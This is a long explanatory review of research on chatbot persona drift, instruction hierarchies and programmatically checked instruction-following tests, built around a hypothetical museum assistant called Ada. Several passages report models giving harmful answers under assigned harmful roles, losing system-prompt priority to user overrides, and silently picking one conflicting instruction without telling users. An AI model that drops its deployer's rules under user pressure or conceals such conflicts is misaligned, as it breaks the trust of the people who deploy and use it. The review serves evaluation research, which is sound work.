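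There were two kinds of dialogue, both over 100 rounds long. In persona-directed dialogues, an interviewer asked the character about childhood, work and tastes. In goal-oriented dialogues, the questions came from real users who wanted things like a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon.

Holding a new long dialogue for every test question would have been too expensive. Instead, the researchers chose ten evenly spaced points in each finished dialogue, from none of it to all of it, and placed the dialogue up to each point before the test questions. They could then ask the model playing Lestat the same question with no preceding dialogue and after a hundred rounds. Only the preceding dialogue differs, so this is causal evidence that the dialogue changes the answer, though it doesn't show how.

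| Test | Change as the dialogue grew | Judge's agreement with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of knowledge, style and staying in character | fell, and further in goal-oriented dialogues | 64% identical, 94% within one point |
| Personality interview | moved away from the character's profile and towards the baseline's | 62% identical, 88% within one point |
| Role-specific questions | win rate fell in both kinds of dialogue | kappa 0.44 |
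| General instructions | win rate rose towards the baseline in interviews; rose and then fell in goal-oriented dialogues | kappa 0.12 |
| IFBench (requirements that a program checks) | mostly no significant change | no judge |
| Refusal of harmful requests | rose towards the baseline | kappa 0.96 |

In goal-oriented dialogues, the ratings were significantly worse by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they became significantly worse only in the final rounds. The early result matters more for Ada, whose visitors want practical help and won't stay for a hundred rounds. (The dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.)

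Every dialogue fit within the amount of text its model could process at once. The longest had 110,000 tokens (words or parts of words), well below its model's limit. Goal-oriented dialogues also caused a larger decline than the other kind at equal length, so the type of dialogue matters as well as the length.

As the persona faded, the model mostly returned to its ordinary behaviour. The researchers looked for sets of words that distinguished each character from the baseline, which was the model without a persona. "Gaston" and "fights" marked the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, while "as an AI" marked the baseline. Over the dialogues, the characters' word sets became rarer and the baseline's became more common. By the end, the researchers found 41% fewer distinguishing sets.

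The judge was a small open model, and one of the authors graded 250 items to check it. Their overall kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.65, which the researchers call substantial. But the judge's reliability varied widely by task. It was almost perfect at spotting refusals, middling on role-specific questions and barely better than chance on general instructions, where it often had to choose between two equally good or bad answers.

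The weak agreement matters for the study's second finding, that a persona makes a model worse at following instructions. The finding seems to hold, because models with a persona did worse than the baseline in most rounds of IFBench, which a program grades. They also did worse on general instructions at first and caught up as the persona faded, but there the judge may have marked them down for Gaston's boasting.

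Larger models lost less of the persona, and adopting it harmed their performance less, although both effects remained significant even in the largest. Newer models may do better. One limitation is that the users' questions were fixed in advance for every model, so no user could react to a lapse. A real visitor might ask Ada why she had suddenly become so cheerful, and that question could bring the model back into character or take it further out.

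### Drift in the default assistant

A model without an assigned persona still has a trained one, the cautious and helpful assistant. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep this persona through long coding sessions, in which they read files, run tools and edit programs for hours. The researchers used 57 real sessions donated by volunteers. They copied a session's context at various points, used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session.

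A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the trained assistant's manner. "I don't have preferences" scored high and "Python" scored low. To separate the effect of the session's content from that of its length, the researchers also asked each question after meaningless filler of the same length. They define the drift gap as the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session, so a positive gap means drift.

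On one long session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Neither a model's maker nor whether it had reasoning training predicted the size of the gap. Among the newer models added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap, at 1.20, and GPT-6 had almost none. The session came from Claude, so most of the other models were reacting to a transcript written by another model. They might drift either less or more in their own sessions.

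In the full collection, the drift was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. It also persisted through compaction, in which a coding tool summarises a long session to save space. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03.

The measured drift depended heavily on the judge. With the main judge, the average gap across the 57 sessions was 0.165, but among the averages from five judges, some were positive and others negative. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most. Ding and colleagues rely more on checks that need no judge. In one, they asked models for a single command with no introduction or formatting. After the real session, four Anthropic models broke this rule more often, while several models from other companies followed it but wrote far longer answers.

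Naming a favourite language may also not be a failure, since a programmer might find it more useful than a disclaimer. The study shows that real work changes a model's manner, but it doesn't show that a persona like Ada's would fade in the same way, because none of the models had been given one.

### Reminding a model of its persona

The obvious remedy is to repeat the instructions. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI without preferences and showed the answer format they wanted. Scores rose almost to the maximum for nearly all models, but this reminder nearly tells the model how to answer a question about preferences. When the researchers tried other format rules, the reminder raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points. A placebo with the same structure but no mention of the persona worked just as well, so at least for formatting,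 any inserted exchange of that kind seems to help.

Leins and colleagues studied when to remind a model of its persona and what to include in the reminder. They gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the persona of a student with ADHD who talks to a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four judges rated the most recent part of the conversation on an 18-item clinical scale from 0 to 54, where a higher score means more visible symptoms.

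| Reminder | Average score at the start and end | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 to 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, when drift appears | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona again, fixed schedule | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona again, when drift appears | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction on the specific behaviour that has drifted | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

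Reminding the model of its persona only after it drifted had no clear advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than telling the model to remember it, but neither effect lasted long. Each reminder applied only to the next reply. On the fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady across stretches that included a reminder and fell by about 5 points across stretches without one.

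The specific instruction did far better, but it had an unfair advantage because a separate model wrote it after seeing which items' scores had changed and by how much. The same scale and judges then measured the result, so the instruction may have led the student to display the items on the list. An independent measure, such as asking teachers whether the student still seemed believable, would help show whether this happened.

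Some of the decline may not be drift. The judges saw only the latest four turns, and a student who has finished describing a chaotic lesson has fewer symptoms to show. Every condition used the same scenario, so the comparison between them is still good causal evidence that reminders help, although it doesn't explain why the persona faded.

For Ada, this suggests that the instruction "keep greetings plain and do not gush" would work better for a museum than "remember that you are Ada". The museum would have to repeat that first instruction throughout the conversation and test whether it makes Ada less useful.

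### Why personas fade

The best-known explanation for persona drift is that the model's attention to the system prompt gradually declines. Attention is the weight a language model gives to each part of the preceding text when it produces a new word. Li and colleagues had two copies of a Llama 2 model talk to each other under different system prompts. Within eight rounds, the copy they were testing followed its own prompt significantly less. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which suggests that some drift in conversations between two models is imitation.

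Li and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt in a smaller Llama 2 model. That share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They caution that this shows only that attention and adherence fall together.

They then tested a method that raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and reduces the other shares so that the total is still 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. Adherence improved, but accuracy on a general knowledge exam fell.

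This is causal evidence that more attention to the prompt makes a model follow it better. It doesn't prove that lost attention caused the drift, because extra attention could also help a model that had drifted for another reason. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that recent text outweighs a distant prompt.

How well a model keeps its persona must depend on the content of the conversation as well as its length. In *Persistent Personas?*, the persona faded faster with practical requests than in interviews of the same length, and in the coding sessions, real work changed the model's manner more than an equal amount of filler.

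In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes as it produces each word. For each model, they subtracted the average activations during full role-play from the average during its normal behaviour. The result is a direction in the activations, the Assistant Axis, with the default assistant near one end and characters such as ghosts and bards towards the other.

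Moving a model's activations along this axis changes its behaviour. A Qwen model given the role of a debugger normally said it was Qwen when asked its name. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant's end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing models towards the assistant's end made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful role.

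The researchers also set a floor on the model's position:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h lies along it, and τ is the floor. The formula changes h only when ⟨h, v⟩ is below the floor, adding just enough to bring it back up. This cut harmful answers to such prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Like the pushing experiments, this result is causal evidence that the axis affects which character a model plays.

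The evidence on drift is weaker. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the default assistant when they helped with code or writing, and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. Their position depended mainly on the user's latest message. The further a model was from the default assistant, the more harmful its answer on the next turn tended to be (correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52), but this doesn't show that the distance caused the harm. The model behaved better when the researchers replayed troubling conversations with the floor in place, which is causal evidence, but only from a handful of cases.

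The axis could explain why practical requests weaken an assigned persona. The default assistant usually handles such requests, so they may pull a model back towards it. In one case, Qwen played a broker of insider information and answered unethical questions. After the user asked for enough ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport. Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't record activations, so the connection to their results is a guess.

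Lu and colleagues found that coding sessions keep a model close to its default persona, but Ding and colleagues found that they change the model's manner. Ding and colleagues used far longer sessions and measured expressed preferences instead of activations. They also tried steering a model along one direction in its activations, but this didn't restore its original score. Lu and colleagues tested three mid-sized models without reasoning, so it is unclear how far the axis accounts for drift in the strongest current systems.

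### Who decides what is in character, and when to drop it

Testing a persona requires knowing how the character would answer, which is often unclear for fictional characters. Luz de Araujo and colleagues, for example, told their models that Lestat changes from a selfish hedonist into a compassionate, thoughtful being, so a kind answer could be in character or badly out of it, depending on the point in the story. The researchers chose fictional characters because they are recognisable and existing tests cover them, and they note that real-world roles can be even vaguer.

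One way around the problem is to have models re-enact scenes from well-known novels, so that the judge can compare the result with the original. A test called CoSER does this, according to *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. Even then, a line that differs from the original may be something the character could plausibly have said.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the argument that the default assistant is also an underspecified fictional character, whose missing details models fill in from patterns in their training data.

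The objection weakens claims about how faithful a model is much more than it weakens the finding that personas fade. Readers may disagree about how kind Lestat should be and still accept that his answers became harder to tell from those of a model with no persona. The museum owns the Ada character, so it can settle the question for her by deciding what counts as reserved.

The other objection is that losing the persona may be an improvement. In *Persistent Personas?*, models refused harmful requests more often as they lost their personas, and in interviews they also got better at following general instructions. Someone who wants a correct answer might prefer that. But these gains came from the models returning to their ordinary behaviour, which anyone can have from the start by not assigning a persona.

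Whether drift does harm depends on what the persona is for. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor that should teach by asking questions. If it starts giving direct answers, the pupil misses the lesson even if every answer is correct. Ada's reserve matters less because her museum ranks facts and length above persona. She should write a warmer sentence if that is the only way to make the opening hours clear, but gushing that makes them no clearer breaks the persona for no benefit. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator must score the persona and the task separately and compare both scores with those of the same model without the persona.

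## Deciding which requirement wins when two conflict

The museum gave Ada a priority line because she can't always meet every rule at once. The line is an instruction to the model about which rule to follow when two conflict, whereas a weight only affects the score. To test whether Ada follows the line, an evaluator has to create conflicts deliberately and decide beforehand which requirement Ada should follow in each.

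### Sources, rankings and exceptions

Some priorities depend on who gave the instruction. The museum's rules normally outrank a visitor's request, and the company that trained the model can set limits that outrank both. Researchers call this ranking of sources an instruction hierarchy.

An explicit order ranks the requirements themselves. Ada's order puts facts first, then length, then style and persona. If a visitor asks for every ticket price and a full answer takes 95 words, she should exceed her word limit rather than leave out a price.

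A conditional exception states when a rule doesn't apply, as in "no bullet lists unless the visitor asks for one". This prevents the conflict, so the two requirements don't need to be ranked.

Ranking instructions by their source can't settle a conflict between two instructions from the same person. In an example from *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026), a user tells a model not to include sender names and later asks who the sender was. The user probably means the question as an exception to the rule but hasn't said so.

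In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed that models rank system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool output. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to put system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages. A developer message comes from whoever builds a product on the model, so in this scheme it would hold the museum's rules.

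*IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to follow this kind of order, includes a procedure for applying it. The procedure starts with all possible replies and keeps only those that obey the highest-ranking source. It then narrows the set with each lower source in turn, ignoring an instruction only if none of the remaining replies could obey it.

### What Ada's priorities settle

Ada's priority line doesn't cover the visitor's request for a list, but the ranking of sources does. The museum outranks the visitor, so Ada shouldn't use bullets.

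The visitor's request still counts, however, because a list doesn't need bullets. Ada could put the hours, the adult price and the child price on separate lines. Under the procedure in *IH-Challenge*, that reply would be better than the composed one, which ignores a request Ada could have met.

Whether the museum would agree depends on why it banned bullets. Separate lines are fine if the problem is that bullets display badly in its chat window, but not if the museum wants Ada to talk in sentences, as a guide would. The evaluator should ask the museum and write the answer into the criterion.

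The priorities also don't specify whether Ada should explain why the visitor isn't getting bullets. If a visitor needs a list because long sentences are hard for them to read, the museum's ban still outranks the request. The museum would presumably want to help, so it would need to add an exception.

### Testing with and without the conflict

A conflict test runs the same task in two versions, one where the requirements are compatible and one where they conflict. For Ada, the compatible version asks for Sunday hours and prices without mentioning format, and the conflicting one asks for them in bullets. The evaluator checks that Ada answered the second without bullets and still met the other seven requirements. The compatible version is needed because a model that always uses bullets would otherwise look like one that obeys visitors over the museum. Checking the other requirements ensures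 that Ada can't pass by refusing to answer.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a reference version that puts all the instructions into a single user message, to show whether a model can do the task at all. The test has 3,538 examples across nine tasks. In one, the system message sets formatting rules and the user asks for an incompatible format. GPT-4o scored 89.0 in the reference version, 85.6 with the instructions aligned and 49.5 with them in conflict. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.3, 82.9 and 14.3 in the same three conditions. In 87% of the failures on formatting rules, the models obeyed only the user.

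The wording of the instructions affected the result, although it shouldn't change which instruction takes priority. On text-generation tasks, the 13 models averaged 50.6 when the system message was strict and the user's request mild, and 10.4 when the system message was mild and the user's request strict.

These models also largely followed the most recent instruction. In two-turn conversations, they averaged 79.6 on the system message's formatting rules when nothing conflicted with them, 59.5 when the first turn did, and 17.7 when the user's latest message did too. When the rules came in the latest message instead, the average was 84.2, even though the earlier turn had conflicted with them.

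Stating the order of authority at the top of the system message hardly helped the models. On tasks such as extraction and classification, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 7.1 to 13.8, while GPT-4o's fell from 71.7 to 65.7.

In *SysBench*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller effect. They wrote 500 system messages based on real ones, each with five user turns, and 549 of the 2,500 turns conflicted with the system message. GPT-4o met all the relevant requirements on 77.8% of aligned turns and 71.4% of conflicting ones. On conflicting turns, Llama 3.1 70B scored less than two percentage points lower, and GPT-3.5 scored higher.

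SysBench's aligned and conflicting turns are different requests, though, so one set may be easier. The model must also satisfy both the user and the system message on an aligned turn, but only the system message on a conflicting one. Zhang and colleagues kept the underlying task the same, so the drop they found is better evidence about which instructions models prioritize.

Both tests define the right outcome in advance, which matters if a judge model grades the replies. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that judge models often prefer a reply that obeys the user but breaks the system prompt. On examples drawn from IHEval, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. Ada's rubric should therefore state that the ban on bullets stands, rather than leave the judge to decide which instruction takes priority.

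### Newer models

More recent models do better on average, but they still vary widely. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user. On average, the models upheld the system prompt's rule in 84.6% of cases, compared with a 96.6% success rate on similar tasks without a conflict. GPT-5.4 reached 98.3% and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. (All three researchers work at HiddenLayer, a security company.)

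A user could cause some of these conflicts by accident. In one, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". Ada's visitor is in the same position, since visitors can't see the museum's rules.

The wording of the system prompt still affects compliance. On 99 scenarios, adding an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. When the prompt prescribed a specific refusal as well, average compliance was 85.0%, but models then had to give that refusal to pass, so the lower figure doesn't mean they broke the original rule more often.

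In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of ordinary rules, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. Each model followed the rules at least 94% of the time when they didn't conflict. When they did, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96% for the best model.

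The researchers tested every pair of conflicting rules twice, swapping which rule was in the system prompt. A model that always wrote prose, regardless of where that instruction appeared, would therefore follow the system prompt exactly half the time. A score of 10% or 96% shows that the source of the instruction mattered, while a score near 50% could simply reflect the model's tendency to follow certain rules wherever they appear.

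They also put both rules in the user's message and counted how often each model followed the first one. Gemma 4 31B followed the rule in the system prompt 45 percentage points more often than that baseline. Two Llama models followed a rule in the system prompt 26 and 29 points less often than one placed first in the user's message.

Laddha and colleagues studied position in more detail by moving the same text around in 1,080 short scenarios. They tested 14 open-weight models, some both with and without reasoning, and used a program to score almost 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time, excluding replies that followed neither. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first between 23% and 63% of the time.

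Qwen 3 models followed a deployer's rule from the start of the conversation in at most 17% of its conflicts with later messages, and Qwen 3.5 models did so in at most 42%. The two gpt-oss models followed it in 63% and 76%. OpenAI's training on its published order of priority for instructions may explain the difference, but the families also differ in chat format. The gpt-oss models also sometimes took no action, and their percentages exclude those replies. Counting them lowers the smaller model's figure to 35%.

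### Rules from prompts, files and users

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as coding agents on 217 tasks, with rules in system prompts, user requests, project files, tool descriptions and saved notes. The researchers removed any contradictions from the tasks, so a model could in principle pass all of the roughly 33 checks on each. The models passed between 80% and 86% of checks on average but met every requirement on only 10% to 28% of tasks, and conflicts between rules can't explain those failures.

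Each task in a separate set of 32 contains one deliberate contradiction. The researchers set no order of authority, and a judge recorded which instruction the model followed. Depending on the model, system prompts beat project files in 61% to 94% of cases, and user requests beat project files in 67% to 96%. Neither system prompts nor user requests consistently beat the other. The system prompt won 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Pro and 36% with Doubao Seed 1.8.

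For each rule, the table gives the share of runs in which each model followed the system prompt after a user asked for the opposite.

| Model | No emoji | Under 300 words | No Git command that discards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
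| MiniMax M2.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGLM 4.6 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 0% | 60% | 25% |

Most models obeyed the system prompt about a destructive command but often ignored it about length. If models simply ranked either the system prompt or the user above the other, each row would be roughly uniform. Each figure comes from only a handful of runs, so small differences mean little, but the gaps between 0% and 100% are unlikely to be due to chance.

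Recording only which requirement won can also miss a good compromise. When a user demanded emoji in code comments, Kimi K2 Thinking followed the ban on emoji but wrote livelier comments in capital letters, which gave the user some of the fun they wanted. Ada's unbulleted lines would be a similar compromise.

In another task, the system prompt required English only, but the user asked for Chinese because they couldn't read English. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to English, and it explained why. That is correct if the system prompt outranks the user, but the user couldn't read the answer. Whoever wrote the rule probably hadn't considered such a user.

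### When the instructions don't decide

Ada's style rules and persona are tied for last in her order of priorities. If the museum added a style rule to welcome every visitor warmly, it could conflict with her reserved persona, and nothing in her prompt would determine which to follow.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing personas with equal authority, such as an affirming and a challenging adviser. The models followed one persona and dropped the other in 45% of replies, and compromised in 30%. A judge found that 35% of the compromises still leaned to one side. When the pair was a quantitative explainer and a plain one, the models almost never chose the quantitative one outright.

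Half of the replies to ordinary tasks didn't mention any tension between the personas. Yet the models raised the conflict 96% of the time when the researchers asked directly whether the two were compatible, so they could recognise it but often didn't tell the user. Other studies also found that models often don't mention conflicts. Using a keyword search, Laddha and colleagues found that at most 2.9% of replies flagged or hedged a conflict between two instructions. In *ConInstruct* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed awareness of the conflict in 32% of replies to instructions with one or two conflicts, and in 64% with five or six.

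*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) presents a test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, that includes 444 prompts whose rules can't all be followed. One prompt, for example, bans the letter "e" but requires the word "telephone". Fifteen models answered the prompts, and programs recorded which rules each answer followed.

Vasileva found three regularities in all 15 models. A requirement to include certain words beat a ban on a letter, a ban on digits beat requirements to include numbers, and sentence patterns close to natural prose beat more artificial ones. Because the ban lost in the first case and won in the second, a general preference for bans or for requirements can't explain both.

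A simpler explanation is that the models follow whichever rule is easier. The table compares each rule's survival rate with how often the models followed it when it was the only rule.

| Rule that usually survived | Survived | Met alone | Rule that usually gave way | Survived | Met alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 73–100% | 98% | Avoid a letter | 0–7% | 47% |
| Use no digits | 84–91% | 99% | Include numbers with a set total | 0% | 49% |
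| Alternate sentence lengths | 56% | 87% | Change sentence length steadily in one direction | 7% | 52% |
| Solve an ordering puzzle | 33% | 65% | Avoid a letter | 7% | 47% |
| Start each sentence with the previous one's last word | 62% | 86% | Never repeat a word | 2% | 47% |

In every row, models kept the rule that they met more often when it was given on its own. A model that reliably includes "telephone" breaks the ban on "e" without having to weigh the two rules. For the last two rows, Vasileva suggests that models keep whichever rule took more planning, but each of those rows has only three prompts, and the difficulty of each rule also explains the results.

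Difficulty doesn't fully explain which requirement wins. Models met a requirement to include equations 88% of the time when it stood alone, but only 4% of the time when it conflicted with the ban on digits. The two rules' success rates alone differed by 11 points, which seems too small a gap to produce such a lopsided result.

Of the 444 prompts, 389 have many rules that can't all be followed at once, rather than two that directly conflict. On these prompts too, models followed easy rules, such as avoiding a given word, 90% to 100% of the time, and met an exact word count 2% to 7% of the time.

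### Habit or priority

These regularities are habits. Vasileva's prompts stated no priorities, so the models would probably have broken the same rule whatever the prompt's writer cared about. When a habit matches the stated order, a model can seem to be following that order. If a museum ranked its ban on digits above its requirement to include numbers, a model that ignored the ranking but habitually kept to the ban would still produce the result the museum wanted.

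To tell the two apart, an evaluator can reverse the priority and keep everything else the same. A model that follows the priority should then break the requirement it kept before. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' swaps reverse priority based on the authority of the source. The emoji and word-limit tasks in OctoBench don't, because the ban or limit is always in the system prompt. A model that avoids emoji by default would score well on the emoji task without giving the system prompt any special authority.

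Laddha and colleagues tested explicit priority orders by giving each instruction a number from 1 to 6 and telling the model that the lower number wins. Their smallest models did little better than chance. Qwen3.5-122B followed the rule in 75.7% of replies with reasoning off and 95.4% with it on, again leaving out replies that followed neither instruction. Leaving those replies out can raise a model's score. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.5% on this measure but 87.1% when the researchers counted every usable reply. The larger reasoning models clearly respond to the stated order, but not reliably enough for a museum to assume that Ada will follow it.

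Ada's prompt is a good test of whether a model follows stated priorities or favours whichever rule comes first. It lists the word limit before the requirement for correct prices, but its priority line ranks facts above length. The evaluator could ask for more prices than fit into 80 words, then repeat the question with a priority line that puts length first. With the original priority line, Ada should give every price and exceed the limit. With the reversed line, she should stay within 80 words and leave some prices out, but the prices she gives should still be correct.

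## Building tests that a program can check

A short program can check whether Ada exceeds her word limit to give a price by counting the words in her reply. Such programs cost little to run and return the same result each time they check the same reply. But they apply definitions literally, so someone has to decide what counts as a word. Someone also has to make sure that one reply can meet all the requirements at once.

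### Rules paired with checkers

IFEval, the test by Zhou and colleagues, has 25 types of rule, each with a short Python function that checks whether a reply follows it. A rule type is a template with blanks, such as "Answer with at most N words". Filling in N completes the rule, and the function receives the same value. Other types require a keyword, a fixed number of bullet points, a postscript or a reply entirely in lowercase.

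Zhou and colleagues built the 541 prompts in four steps. They first added one to three random rules to a basic request, such as writing an essay. They then had a language model pick out illogical combinations, which they removed. Next, they had a model rephrase the remaining prompts so that the test wouldn't depend on one wording. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

Strict scoring runs the function on the reply exactly as the model wrote it, so it can fail a reply that a person would pass. Suppose a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts "I do like the cake" in bold. The asterisks that mark bold break an exact text match. Loose scoring therefore runs the function on eight versions of the reply and passes the reply if any version passes. The eight are the original and every combination of three edits: removing the asterisks,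 dropping the first line and dropping the last line. Dropping lines removes remarks like "Sure, here it is:" and "Hope it helps."

Under loose scoring, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 followed every rule rose by 2.4 points, to 79.3%. Some of the extra passes may be wrong. If Ada writes 84 words and puts "Good morning. I am Ada." on its own line at the top, strict scoring correctly fails her. Loose scoring drops those five words and passes her at 79. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues use the loose score to supplement the strict one. A large gap between the two is a sign that someone should read the replies.

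### Two checkers for Ada

Two of Ada's requirements need only a few lines of pseudocode:

```
word_limit(reply):
    words = split reply at spaces and line breaks
    pass if the number of words is 80 or less

no_exclamation_marks(reply):
    pass if "!" does not appear anywhere in reply
```

The first checker counts 28 words in Ada's composed reply. A program that counts unbroken runs of letters and digits would count 30, because the colons split 10:00 and 17:00 in two. The first checker also counts "10:00–17:00" as one word but "10:00 – 17:00" as three, because the spaces make the dash a separate word. A reply that a person would count as 80 words can therefore fail because the checker counts 81.

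The prompt in Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation avoids such disputes by defining a word as anything between spaces, so "state-of-the-art" is one word. The museum could do the same, but no visitor will notice an 81st word, so it would be simpler to have a person check the replies within two or three words of the limit.

If the museum has an exhibition titled "Ahoy! Three Centuries of Sailors", the second checker would fail Ada for giving the title correctly. It would also fail her for including a picture if her chat window uses Markdown, a markup for formatting text. The Markdown code for an image begins with an exclamation mark that the visitor never sees.

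The program could delete markup and anything in quotation marks before the search, but then Ada could write, "As we say here, 'Do come and see us!'" and pass. A list of exact exhibition titles would make a narrower exception, though the museum would have to keep the list up to date.

Other requirements are harder to check with a text search. A program that searches for "10:00", "17:00", "£12" and "£6" would pass a reply with the adult and child prices swapped.

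How a checker defines a word can also decide the result in a published test. One task in ComplexIF, the test by Xu and colleagues, asked for a poem in which the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". The checker failed the reply, although the other links were correct. Xu and colleagues present this as a lapse in precise control, which it is under their definition, but a program that split words at hyphens would have accepted the link.

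### Errors in published checkers

Some published checkers are wrong. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), which tests models on reworded IFEval prompts, first had to repair a few of the originals. One prompt required the "#" character at least four times, but its function could count only the letters a to z. Another required the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas and to use no commas. In other cases, the prompt contradicted the value given to the function or contained a misleading typo. Zhou and colleagues had missed all of these errors in their manual check.

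An evaluator can look for such errors by grading a sample of replies by hand, without seeing the program's results, and then comparing the two. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which tests models with up to 20 rules per prompt, used this method on 19 checkers. Eighteen agreed with the hand labels on every reply, though one of them first had to be fixed because it mistook the opening line of a code block for a short title. The other checker, which looked for at least two named sources, wrongly failed three of 15 replies.

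The samples contained only 15 to 31 replies per checker, so a checker that made no errors on 15 replies could still have a true error rate as high as 18%. *LexInstructEval* (2025), a test of detailed rules about wording, reports a larger audit, in which its program agreed with human experts on 97% of 500 cases.

Errors can also arise before any checker runs, when a program separates the answer from the rest of the output. Vasileva's program scored only the text between a pair of answer tags. If a model left out the tags, the program ran the checkers on the whole response, which could include the model's reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in 47% of its responses. It ranked third of 15 models by task pass rate but eleventh by requirement pass rate, a mismatch that Vasileva attributes to the missing tags. Leaving out the tags is a failure to follow instructions, but under this method that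 one omission could make a model fail every requirement in the task.

### Rules held out from training

Once IFEval's rules and functions were public, developers could train models on them. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that high scores partly reflected practice on those 25 rule types. Their test, IFBench, has 58 new types, each with its own checker. One requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. To make the test's 300 prompts, the researchers attached the rules to previously unpublished requests from real chatbot users, and people checked that each rule suited its request.

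Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, while many models, including some with only 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult rules in IFBench, so the gap doesn't prove that models had overfitted to IFEval.

Their training experiments are more direct evidence. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for each reply that passes the checkers. In one comparison, a model trained on IFEval's own rule types but with different numbers, such as a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. It scored lower than a model trained on the test's range. A model trained on a wider range did about as well or better. Some of what models learn is therefore tied to particular numbers, so an evaluator could test Ada with limits of 60 and 100 words as well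 as 80.

### Building a conversation step by step

ComplexIF reuses IFBench's rules but spreads them over a conversation. For the part of the test that programs check, Xu and colleagues built each task as follows.

1. A language model strips a request from an existing test down to its topic. "Describe this kettle in under 50 words" would become "Describe this kettle". The researchers drop any request that consists only of format rules.
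2. A program draws one to three of IFBench's rules and fills in their numbers and keywords.
3. A second model plays the user and plans between 4 and 10 messages on the topic. It asks only for content, since a request for a table, for example, could contradict one of the rules.
4. The first rule goes into the opening message and any others into later ones. A model rewrites each rule so that it reads naturally there, under orders to keep "8" as "8" and never write "eight". A program then compares the result with the original rule, and the researchers discard the task if any number or quoted phrase has changed or disappeared.
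5. A strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, answers the messages in turn. The simulated user adapts each new message to the previous answer, but if that loses a number or a quotation, it sends the planned message instead.
6. The strong model writes up to eight final replies. The task survives if at least one of them meets every requirement.

The comparison in step 4 checks numbers and quotations but not the words around them. If the rewriting model changed "at least 8" to "at most 8", the program would not detect the change. Step 6 would catch some of these mistakes, because a reply that followed the altered wording would usually fail the original checker.

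The pipeline produced 2,243 tasks. The researchers removed 26 that were too long for some models and 71 with rules that don't combine well. About 65% of the rest had a single requirement, and some rule types appeared in more than 100 tasks while others appeared in only one. They therefore chose a more balanced subset of 1,245.

### Screening out impossible combinations

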